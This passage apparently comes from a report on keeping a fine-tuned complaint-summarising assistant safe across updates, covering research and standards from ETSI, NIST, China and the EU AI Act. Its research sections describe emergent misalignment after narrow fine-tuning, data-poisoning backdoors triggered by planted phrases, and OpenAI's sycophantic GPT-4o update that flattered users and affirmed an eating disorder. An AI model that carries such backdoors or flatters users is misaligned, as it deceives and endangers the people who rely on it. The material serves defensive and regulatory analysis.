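In the studies so far, fine-tuning weakened something the supplier had trained in, but training on a narrow bad habit can also produce bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's summary in Japanese, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. One answer was that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent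 misalignment.

The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. A referee notes in the *Peer Review File* that the effect vanished when the users in the training examples openly asked for insecure code. The code was just as bad, so the effect apparently depended on the implied deceit. A reviewer who scanned the training data for bad code would therefore have treated two very different datasets alike.

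Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the writer would do after a betrayal, and had another model grade the completions. To separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general, they compared each model fine-tuned on insecure code with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o misbehaved again, but only two of the 12 open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others did so in one of two runs.

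Other kinds of training data affect smaller models as well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises earlier work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips for extreme sports had this effect in three families of models. In that work, one minimal adapter was enough to produce the effect.

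Ordinary summaries of kettle complaints are very different from bad medical advice, and none of these experiments trained a model on support tickets. The more likely danger for the company is a batch of examples with a consistent fault, such as summaries by an employee who leaves out every injury that might lead to a claim. The company could reasonably fear that the model would learn other bad behaviour from these besides omitting injuries, but that is a guess based on the experiments on code and advice.

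### Poisoned training data

Attackers sometimes change a model's behaviour deliberately through data poisoning. They plant examples in the training data so that the model learns a hidden response, or backdoor, to a trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

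In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document had a snippet of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

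With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents were not enough. In a separate test, the team poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

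This evidence has limits. Thirteen billion weights is small compared with the leading models, and gibberish is a mild form of damage. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that suppliers carry out later, though in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

The finding still matters for the ticket assistant because the assistant is trained on tickets, which anyone can open. An attacker who sent a few hundred complaints containing the same odd phrase could get them into the fine-tuning set. But the attacker would control only half of each example, since an employee writes the summary, whereas Souly and colleagues wrote both halves. The employee's summary is a safeguard that the company would lose if it began training on summaries written by the assistant.

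Tests rarely find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. When Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor, it failed 4.2 per cent of their plain test requests, but 63.3 per cent when three "magic words" were added. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes an experiment in which even the training data would look clean. Researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model took on the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first film.

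### Successive versions of commercial models

Suppliers release new versions because they are better overall, and the evidence mostly supports this, but customers can still lose something they relied on. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the June version less often followed instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, got much better at the same task over that period.

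Santos de Moura and colleagues offer the fullest recent comparison of security across model versions. They took three successive versions from each of seven model families, the latest released in August 2026. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 programming tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. None of the prompts mentioned security. One test checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on an input crafted to exploit a particular weakness.

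In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first flagship did, but no family closed the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure. Among the newest flagships, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's gap at the first attempt was not significantly narrower than it had been two versions earlier.

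Newer models also got worse on some individual weaknesses, which the averages did not show. On integer overflow, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst rate of any of the newest models, although the previous version had an almost clean record. The loss with the clearest explanation was on a search task, which older models solved with a plain text search. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's search text as a pattern to interpret, which is more powerful but lets an attacker write a pattern that ties up the server. Each task is a single function, so the results are weaker evidence about whole applications. The researchers advise developers to rerun their security checks after every change of model.

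A better average can also conceal individual cases that got worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7 per cent of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. Llama 3 got wrong 21.8 per cent of those that Llama 3.1 got right, so the upgrade was an improvement overall. If the ticket assistant's old model had summarised 9,000 out of 10,000 tickets correctly, the same rate of loss would make about 600 of those summaries wrong, even if the total improved. With a different prompt, the losses were much higher for nearly all model families, so the company can't assume that somebody else's figure applies to its own system.

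Developers cannot easily predict which answers an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates on six benchmarks for a warning sign, such as the new model's low confidence in its answer. Different signs worked for different tasks, but none worked for all.

Users can also misdescribe how a system's quality has changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT generations on conversations about psychological distress and found that empathy scores were flat across models. The models did differ in crisis detection and in the safety of their advice, on which GPT-4o scored highest.

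### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of an update also involved GPT-4o. Since launching the model in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to it in ChatGPT, all under the same name. It began rolling out another on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

Users soon noticed that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with whatever they wrote. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that ChatGPT supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg report in which a user posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them.

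The cause was the training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

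The update had been through the company's normal review:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations with the power to block a launch | Mostly aimed at harm by malicious users; no test for sycophancy |

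OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published guidelines for the model discourage it, but the company did not measure it in the launch review. The model's metrics were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI relied on the metrics and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A longer account followed on 2 May. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and announce even subtle updates.

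Most of what the public knows about the review comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to present the episode as an honest oversight. The account is still credible because it damages the company. OpenAI had the old weights, the new weights and a record of each change in the update, and hundreds of millions of people used the product every week, but it did not foresee how the changes would act together.

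### Defences that worked

Stopping fine-tuning early gave the best results against emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that it learned the task before it began to misbehave. In five of the seven runs with misbehaviour, they could pick a copy that had at least 90 per cent of the skill and no detectable misalignment. In the other two, the safe copy had 75 and 87 per cent of the skill. OpenAI doesn't give customers such copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained it at 3 per cent of the normal learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. With medical data, early stopping avoided the spread of untruthful answers in 67 per cent of cases. Early stopping requires testing every saved copy for the particular misbehaviour, so it would not have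 helped with a fault that nobody was measuring.

Mixing safety examples into the training data helps somewhat. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. When Qi and colleagues added 500 harmful requests with refusals to the data, the rate was 19.7 per cent. With 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent, so adding even more would probably not have brought the rate back to its original level.

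SafeLoRA corrects a model's weights after fine-tuning. It compares the supplier's model before and after safety training to find the directions in the weights that matter for safety, then pulls fine-tuning changes back towards those directions if they stray too far. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on school mathematics, where one setting cut harmful answers from 6.9 to 3.2 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. The safest setting reduced harmful answers to 2.5 per cent but cut accuracy from 68 to 50 per cent. On a Qwen model trained on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was both less accurate and more harmful than plain fine-tuning.

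In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty such methods and present a software library for comparing them. Researchers typically test a method on their own damaged model with their own judge, so the published figures are hard to compare. Many methods also need the model's weights, which a company doesn't have if its supplier hosts the model. The company can still choose its training examples, keep the training light, pin the model version and test the resulting model.

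### Tracing effects from the change

The argument for testing only the affected part of a program assumes that the developer knows exactly what changed. The company can know this about its own changes to the assistant's fine-tuning, prompts and tools if it records them, and pinning the version prevents a silent swap. The assumption fails for drift and for updates that a supplier makes without notice.

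Knowing how a model's weights were changed is not enough to predict how its behaviour will change. Training on insecure code altered models' answers about humanity, and training on school mathematics altered how they handled harmful requests. The size and direction of an effect depended on the original model, the random seed and the test questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* offers no general way to predict which answers an update will make worse, and the mechanism behind emergent misalignment remains unclear.

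Some changes are still riskier than others. A gentle fine-tuning run on tickets much like last month's should carry less risk than a long one on new material, and light compression should carry less risk than heavy compression. The company can use these rules of thumb to decide how thoroughly to test a change, but not to justify skipping a test, because the exceptions are frequent and large.

Old test results stay valid without new tests only when the files, prompts, documents and tickets are all the same as before. Once the weights change, the company has to measure the assistant's behaviour again, including behaviour it did not intend to change. After the March fine-tuning, for example, it needs to check that the assistant still reports a kettle fire, even if no customer in the new examples mentioned a fire.

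## What the baselines written for AI require

A baseline for AI could require fresh tests of behaviour after every update. The baselines written so far call for a full reassessment only after "major" or "important" updates, and they define neither word. In Europe, the reassessment is recommended rather than required.

The European baseline is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies the EU recognises as makers of European standards.

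### From a British code to a European standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the original text. It consulted on a draft in the summer of 2024 and published the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) on 31 January 2025. This code is separate from DSIT's code for software vendors. Many respondents to the consultation wanted help putting the AI code into practice, so DSIT commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT firm Kainos. DSIT then submitted the AI code and the guide to ETSI.

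ETSI published the code as a technical specification in April 2025 and the guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a month later. On 8 December 2025 it adopted the code as a European Standard. This ranks higher than a technical specification because national standards bodies must adopt it and withdraw any of their own standards that conflict with it, in this case by 30 September 2026. The guide is not binding and still refers to the earlier specification, but the provisions it quotes are nearly the same in the new standard.

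The standard applies to AI models and the systems built on them, including generative AI. Academics who build AI only for research and never deploy it are outside its scope. ETSI treats AI security as a branch of cybersecurity, so most of the requirements concern attacks, leaks and breakdowns. A summary that is merely bad gets less attention. The 13 principles fall into five lifecycle phases:

| Phase | Principles |
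|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats to AI. 2. Design for security as well as performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
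| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

### Requirements and recommendations on change

Each principle contains several provisions. ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Following the standard is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to conform, or has promised a customer that it will, has to meet every "shall" that applies to it. It can decline a "should". These are the main provisions on change:

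| Provision | What the organisation does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Repeats its threat modelling and risk management when somebody adds or updates a setting | Shall |
| 5.2.1-2 | Tracks its AI assets and keeps them under version control | Shall |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Repeats its data checks when it revises a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning | Shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Re-runs evaluations on released models that it intends to use | Shall |
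| 5.2.5-1 | Tests the models and systems it releases as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Makes sure that it can restore a known good state | Should |
| 5.2.4-3 | Keeps a log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration | Should |
| 5.4.1-2 | Treats a major update as a new version of the model and tests its security afresh | Should |
| 5.4.1-3 | Helps customers evaluate a changed model, for example through previews | Should |
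| 5.4.2-2 | Analyses logs for unexpected behaviour, such as the effects of drift or poisoned data | Should |
| 5.4.2-4 | Monitors performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security | Should |

Threat modelling, in the first row, means working out who might attack a system and how. Most of the requirements are preparation of this kind. The organisation must know what its system consists of, think about attackers and clean its data. Most of the recommendations are about finding out how the system behaves after a change.

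The difference is sharpest in the maintenance phase, which has eight provisions. Three are binding requirements to supply security updates, plan for cases where no update is possible, and log what the system and its users do. The other five, on evaluating changed models and monitoring their behaviour, are recommendations. An organisation could therefore meet the binding provisions without reviewing its logs.

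Two binding provisions from the development phase narrow this gap. Whoever releases a model must have tested it, and whoever intends to use a "released model" must re-run evaluations on it. A new version of a model presumably counts as a released model, so both provisions would apply to updates. It is more natural to read them as requiring some evaluation of every release, with the organisation deciding how thorough it is, than as requiring a full security test each time. If every update already needed a full test, ETSI would hardly have written a separate recommendation for major ones.

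ETSI does not specify which evaluations to run or what result is good enough. In the guide, a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model can look up the provider's external evaluations instead of running its own. This would be nearly useless for the ticket assistant, because the supplier evaluates its own model, not the version that the company fine-tunes on several thousand tickets.

### The meaning of "major"

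The standard's list of definitions does not include "major", but the guide gives three examples of a major update. In the first, a chatbot's developers switch to a new major version of the underlying model. In the second, a company does "major retraining" of a fraud detection model on new datasets. In the third, a firm that sells access to a language model releases "a major new version" with additional endpoints, which are points where other programs can connect. All three examples use the word they are meant to explain, and each describes either a large piece of work or a new version number.

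Neither a model's name nor its developer's expectations are a safe guide to whether an update is major. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update under an unchanged name and expected the difference to be subtle. A company that applied ETSI's examples would probably have classed the update as minor, if it had noticed the change at all.

The regimes for ordinary software classify changes by their effect. Under Common Criteria a change is major if it substantially affects assurance, and under the Cyber Resilience Act the manufacturer looks for new or greater risks. ETSI could have borrowed either definition, but nobody can reliably predict how retraining will alter a model's behaviour, so a company would have to test the new model to find out whether the change was major enough to need testing. A workable definition has to use something the company can check before testing, such as whether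 the supplier's model changed or the new training data covers a new subject.

ETSI doesn't set a review interval either. It recommends "regular" reviews of the threat model and says developers should suggest a review frequency in their documentation. Its guide is more specific about ordinary software. In one example, a company patches critical vulnerabilities in third-party components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30. The nearest equivalent for language models is a suggestion to include attacks on them in an annual penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. A separate specification, ETSI (2026), covers automated, continuing assessment.

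### Three updates of the ticket assistant

Suppose that in the same month, a support manager edits the system prompt to ask for friendlier summaries, the developers carry out the monthly fine-tuning on recent tickets, and the company moves to a new version of its supplier's model. The company both adapts the assistant and runs it, so under ETSI's standard it has the duties of a developer and of a system operator.

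ETSI counts system prompts as configuration, so the prompt edit triggers the requirement to repeat the threat modelling. The company has to consider whether the new wording helps an attacker, which could be worthwhile. If the manager had asked the assistant to quote customers in their own words, for example, a fraudster could use a complaint to get a false message to a support worker. But threat modelling wouldn't detect that the assistant now puts the urgency rating in the middle of a sentence, because no attacker is involved. A regression test would detect it, but ETSI does not clearly require one for a prompt edit.

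The company must assess the risks of the edit, but the specific provision on prompts does not require it to log the edit. Other requirements fill most of this gap. Developers must keep an audit trail of how prompts are managed, and version control is required for all AI assets. ETSI's guide treats the system prompt as one of these assets. In its example, only data scientists can open the prompt, and they can change it only through an automated release process. A log records the date, the person and a description of each change, and altering a prompt that enforces safety rules triggers an alert. A company that copied this example would remove the support manager's access to the prompt. Improving a disappointing summary would take longer, but each edit would go through the same checks as new code.

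The binding provisions help most with the monthly fine-tuning. ETSI doesn't define "continuous learning", but monthly training on new tickets seems close enough that the company would have to repeat the data checks. These checks could remove names and addresses, flag an odd phrase that appears in hundreds of complaints, and catch an employee who leaves injuries out of summaries. They won't catch everything, and ETSI notes that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

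The company therefore needs a way back to an earlier version. ETSI recommends this but does not require it. The guide suggests that chatbot developers back up their prompts, retrieval data and configuration, and notes that a known good state is hard to maintain for a system with frequent updates. The supplier hosts the assistant's fine-tuned weights, so the company can return to the February version only if the supplier still has it.

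Whether fine-tuning also calls for a full new security test depends on what counts as "major". Few people would apply the word to a routine that the company repeats twelve times a year. Yet Fraser and colleagues found that even repeated runs on the same examples can produce models that behave differently. The company still has to test what it releases as part of a security assessment. But a summary that omits a kettle fire isn't an obvious security failure, so the company could meet every requirement and follow every recommendation without checking for such omissions.

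When the supplier releases a new model, the company has to re-run its evaluations before using it and tell the support staff about the update in advance. The guide adds automated tests to check that the guardrails, the rules that limit what the assistant may write, still work. ETSI requires developers to notify their customers of security updates, but it only recommends that they help customers deal with other model changes, through previews or access to numbered versions. The company won't know to re-run its evaluations if the supplier replaces the model without telling it, so it would do well to write version pinning into the contract.

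ETSI's guide is mistaken about drift. It recommends no action to detect drift in its example chatbot, because the developers don't use customers' messages for training. But drift comes from changes in what customers write, whether or not the developers train on it. ETSI partly corrects this elsewhere in the guide by suggesting alerts when the share of failed queries passes a threshold, and a record of how often a human has to take over a conversation. Either would show some kinds of drift, although support workers would first have to notice that a summary was wrong.

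### NIST's additions to an existing catalogue

ETSI wrote a new document for AI, while NIST is extending the catalogue of controls that federal agencies already use. It is doing this through overlays, which tailor controls to one type of technology. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An executive order of 29 September 2026 then told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so on 20 October NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). Only the wording changed, and the five planned use cases still include ordinary forecasting models and language model assistants. NIST left its older documents as they were.

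NIST's overlays are behind schedule. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and planned to issue the first draft overlay early in the fiscal year starting that October. In January 2026 it instead released a 12-page outline, NIST (2026), and set a new target of April to June 2026 for the first two drafts and 2027 for the finished series. In late October 2026 the project page still had only the concept paper and the outline. The outline covers predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts rather than writing text. The ticket assistant belongs in the volume on generative AI, which is planned next.

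NIST's method has three steps:

1. Take NIST's list of known attacks on AI systems and match each attack to controls in the catalogue.
2. Mark the controls that an organisation should already have, on the assumption that it has implemented the moderate set.
3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

The company with the ticket assistant would fit this scheme well, because its system has a moderate rating. It would keep its existing controls and learn how each applies to a model. Three controls in the outline deal directly with change:

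- **CM-2, baseline configuration.** The record of what the system consists of should also cover the machine learning software, the data pipeline and the model's own configuration.
- **CM-4, impact analyses.** The outline warns that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior", and extends the analysis to the model's behaviour and the data pipeline.
- **RA-5, vulnerability scanning.** The organisation scans when it deploys the system, after "significant" changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that it chooses according to risk.

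The warning under CM-4 is the plainest official acknowledgement that small changes to an AI system can have large effects. The impact analysis is a limited remedy because it takes place before the change, when the effects of retraining are hardest to foresee. It would work better together with CM-4(1), an enhancement that requires the organisation to try out changes in a separate test environment first. CM-4(1) is not in the moderate set, but NIST lists it as a candidate for the overlay, along with more than 40 other controls and enhancements.

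The outline gives 11 sample entries, five of which are already in the moderate set. For all 11, NIST expands the discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies each control. For one of them, RA-5, it also recommends when to scan. It does not reword any of the requirements. Auditors can therefore check an AI system with a scheme they already know, but most of the new material is commentary, and an organisation can satisfy a control without acting on the commentary. NIST calls these entries illustrative, so the drafts may be stricter, but it has told organisations that they can borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

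### China's pass marks

Unlike ETSI and NIST, China sets a score that a model must reach. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T marks a national standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but this one carries more weight in practice because the authorities designed it to support the registration of AI services that can shape public opinion.

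The subject is broader than cybersecurity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the standard is mostly about what a model writes. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. An answer passes if it contains none of them. The pass marks are as follows:

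| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
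| The model's answers, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent mark for answers are requirements in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. A provider could meet the first refusal mark by making its model refuse everything, but the model would then fail the second. Assessors draw the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which they update at least once a month to cover new risks.

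The standard is much less exact about updates. Providers must have a safety strategy for updates and a procedure for reassessing the model after "important" ones. An assessor checks that a record exists for each important update. The standard includes retesting after any update only as an example of a measure that providers may adopt. It doesn't define "important", so Chinese providers are as free as European ones to decide that an update is too small to require a new assessment.

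A provider has good reason to use that freedom, because people have to grade at least 1,000 answers for content and 600 for refusal in each assessment. At two minutes per answer, that takes about 53 hours, or 640 hours a year for a model assessed after every monthly update. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

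A fixed pass mark can also miss a decline in performance. Suppose that 98 per cent of a model's answers are acceptable in March and 91 per cent in April. The model passes both times, although the share of unacceptable answers has more than quadrupled. Comparing the two results would reveal the decline, but the standard doesn't require it.

The ticket assistant would be out of scope, because the standard covers services to the public and only the company's staff read the summaries. If the company offered a similar assistant to customers in China, repeating another person's address would count as a failure under the personal information heading. A summary that left out a kettle fire has no obvious place among the 31 risks. The pass marks apply to risks that worry the Chinese authorities, so a company would still have to write its own test for the faults that matter to its customers.

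The three approaches differ most in how they handle tests and intervals:

| | ETSI standard | NIST overlays | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a change | Some evaluation of each released model; a full new security test after major updates is only recommended | Impact analysis before each change; new scan after significant model changes | New assessment after important updates |
| Pass mark | None | Quality measures that the organisation chooses | Fixed percentages |
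| Review interval | None; developers should suggest one | The organisation sets its own | Monthly refresh of test questions; "regular" monitoring |
| Status in late 2026 | Adopted | Outline only | In force since November 2025 |

### Checks on conformity, and use so far

Assessors need an agreed method to apply a requirement such as "re-run evaluations" consistently. Without one, one assessor might accept a supplier's published test scores as an evaluation, while another might insist on tests with the company's own tickets. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on how to assess a system against the standard. That document was unfinished when the standard came out, and a January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, still described it as in development.

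There seem to be no public figures on how many organisations follow the standard, but formal adoption is easier to trace. Estonia was among the early adopters. Its national edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published by the standards body EVS, has been valid since 31 December 2025. EVS lists no related EU directive or regulation, so meeting the standard is apparently not a recognised way to prove compliance with the AI Act. The UK government promised to update its code to match ETSI's text, and the January notice said that this would happen soon, but DSIT's page for the code lists no change since its publication.

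The standard has no legal force, so it will probably spread through contracts, if it spreads at all. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme that helps organisations take part in standards work, expects organisations to cite the standard in internal policies, supplier requirements and procurement. The ticket company could require its model supplier to conform, and its own business customers could require the same of the assistant. But a contract that merely refers to the standard leaves its recommendations optional. A buyer who wants a new test after each major update has to write that into the contract and define "major".

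### The case for general wording

ETSI has good reason to keep its provisions vague, because they have to suit very different organisations. The guide illustrates this with four examples: a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model, a firm that sells fraud detection, a large provider of language models, and a small organisation that gives away a model for legal work. The fraud detection firm can publish hashes of its models so that clients can verify their copies, but the chatbot company has no model to hash. In some markets the fraud detector learns continuously from new transactions, so there is no moment when an update begins. A rule such as "retest whenever more than 5 per cent of the weights change" would be meaningless for the chatbot company, which never sees the weights, and would miss the prompt edits that change its product.

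Standards also take a long time to write. The British consultation took place in the summer of 2024, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the result. A supplier that releases a new model a few times a year would have replaced its product several times in those two years. Any test or score the drafters had chosen in 2024 would have been out of date before most organisations had to use it. ETSI can put finer detail into documents that are easier to revise, and it has announced a technical report that applies the standard to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications "where necessary". The report's subjects include deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, but the announcement doesn't mention updates.

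A third argument concerns the resources that compliance requires. The small organisation in ETSI's guide has volunteers instead of the security department a large provider would have. If the standard required a full penetration test after every update, such an organisation would either ignore the standard or stop updating its model, which would leave known faults in place. China's figures show that precise requirements take more resources to meet and can still settle little, because a score of 90 per cent depends on how hard the questions are, and different assessors can build different question banks.

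These arguments justify leaving out numbers, but not making the most important steps optional. A baseline could require even the small organisation to test behaviour after each retraining and let it decide how large the test should be. General wording also works better when someone outside the organisation reviews how the organisation applies it. In Common Criteria, the developer decides whether a change is minor, but a certification body reads the reasoning. Under ETSI's standard, at least until an assessment scheme is in place, the people who decide whether an update is major would often have to pay for the test themselves.

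ETSI could borrow NIST's practice of leaving some values for each organisation to set and record. One binding sentence would be enough, requiring the organisation to state in writing which updates it considers major and how often it reviews the system. The ticket company might count as major any new version of the supplier's model, any training data from a new product line or in a new language, any new tool, and any prompt edit that affects the rules on injuries or personal data. The company would still choose its own definition, but it would have to do so before the next update was ready, and a customer or an auditor could read the definition and object to it.

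## When a changed AI system counts as a new one

ETSI leaves each organisation to decide which updates are major. The EU's AI Act legally defines a "substantial modification". If a change to a high-risk system meets that definition, the result counts as a new system, and the provider must assess it again.

High-risk systems are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive purposes in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk. The ticket assistant is almost certainly not, because summarising complaints is not a listed purpose.

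The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider carries out a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 43, providers of hiring systems do this themselves, without an outside body. Spain's AI supervision agency reproduces the article in a guide for companies (AESIA, 2025).

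### The conditions of the test

Article 3(23) applies to changes made after a system is on the market or in use. It combines three conditions:

substantial modification = not foreseen AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose altered)

"Not foreseen" means that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) concludes that retraining is therefore a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan for it. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented. A system that learns from its users may stay within known bounds even though nobody can predict how it will change, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Commission has not yet addressed whether such a change is foreseen. Drift in the incoming data seems to fall outside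 the definition of substantial modification, which requires a change to the system.

AESIA applies the "not foreseen" condition only to changes that affect compliance, so any change of purpose would be substantial. Applying the condition to changes of purpose as well would make little practical difference, because a purpose that the provider foresaw and assessed is already part of the intended purpose.

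The compliance condition covers more than changes to the model. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that a new explanation screen, revised instructions or a different procedure for overriding the system can all affect compliance, because the Act has requirements on transparency and human oversight. But the word "affected" does not specify how large the effect must be, or whether an improvement counts. On a strict reading, any change in accuracy affects compliance with the accuracy requirement, while on a lenient one, compliance is affected only if the system might no longer meet a requirement.

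Recital 128 in the Act's preamble adds to the uncertainty by treating a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, whereas the article requires that compliance "is affected". Almost every unplanned retraining would be substantial under the recital, since nobody can rule out an effect in advance. Under the article, the provider has to test the new model to find out, as with ETSI's "major" updates.

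*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes the strictest rule. It identifies each configuration of a system by a digest, similar to a file's hash, and treats any change to the configuration as a substantial modification, so nobody has to judge whether a change is large enough. But if the configuration included the system prompt, correcting a spelling mistake in it would make the system new. The rule also drops two of the Act's conditions, since it would count changes that the provider foresaw and changes that affect neither compliance nor purpose.

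### Origins in EU product rules

The Act's authors took the term from EU product law. The European Commission explains that law in a handbook called the Blue Guide, which is not binding. Under the 2022 edition, a modified product is a new product if it meets three criteria:

1. The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the first risk assessment did not foresee this.
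2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Somebody supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

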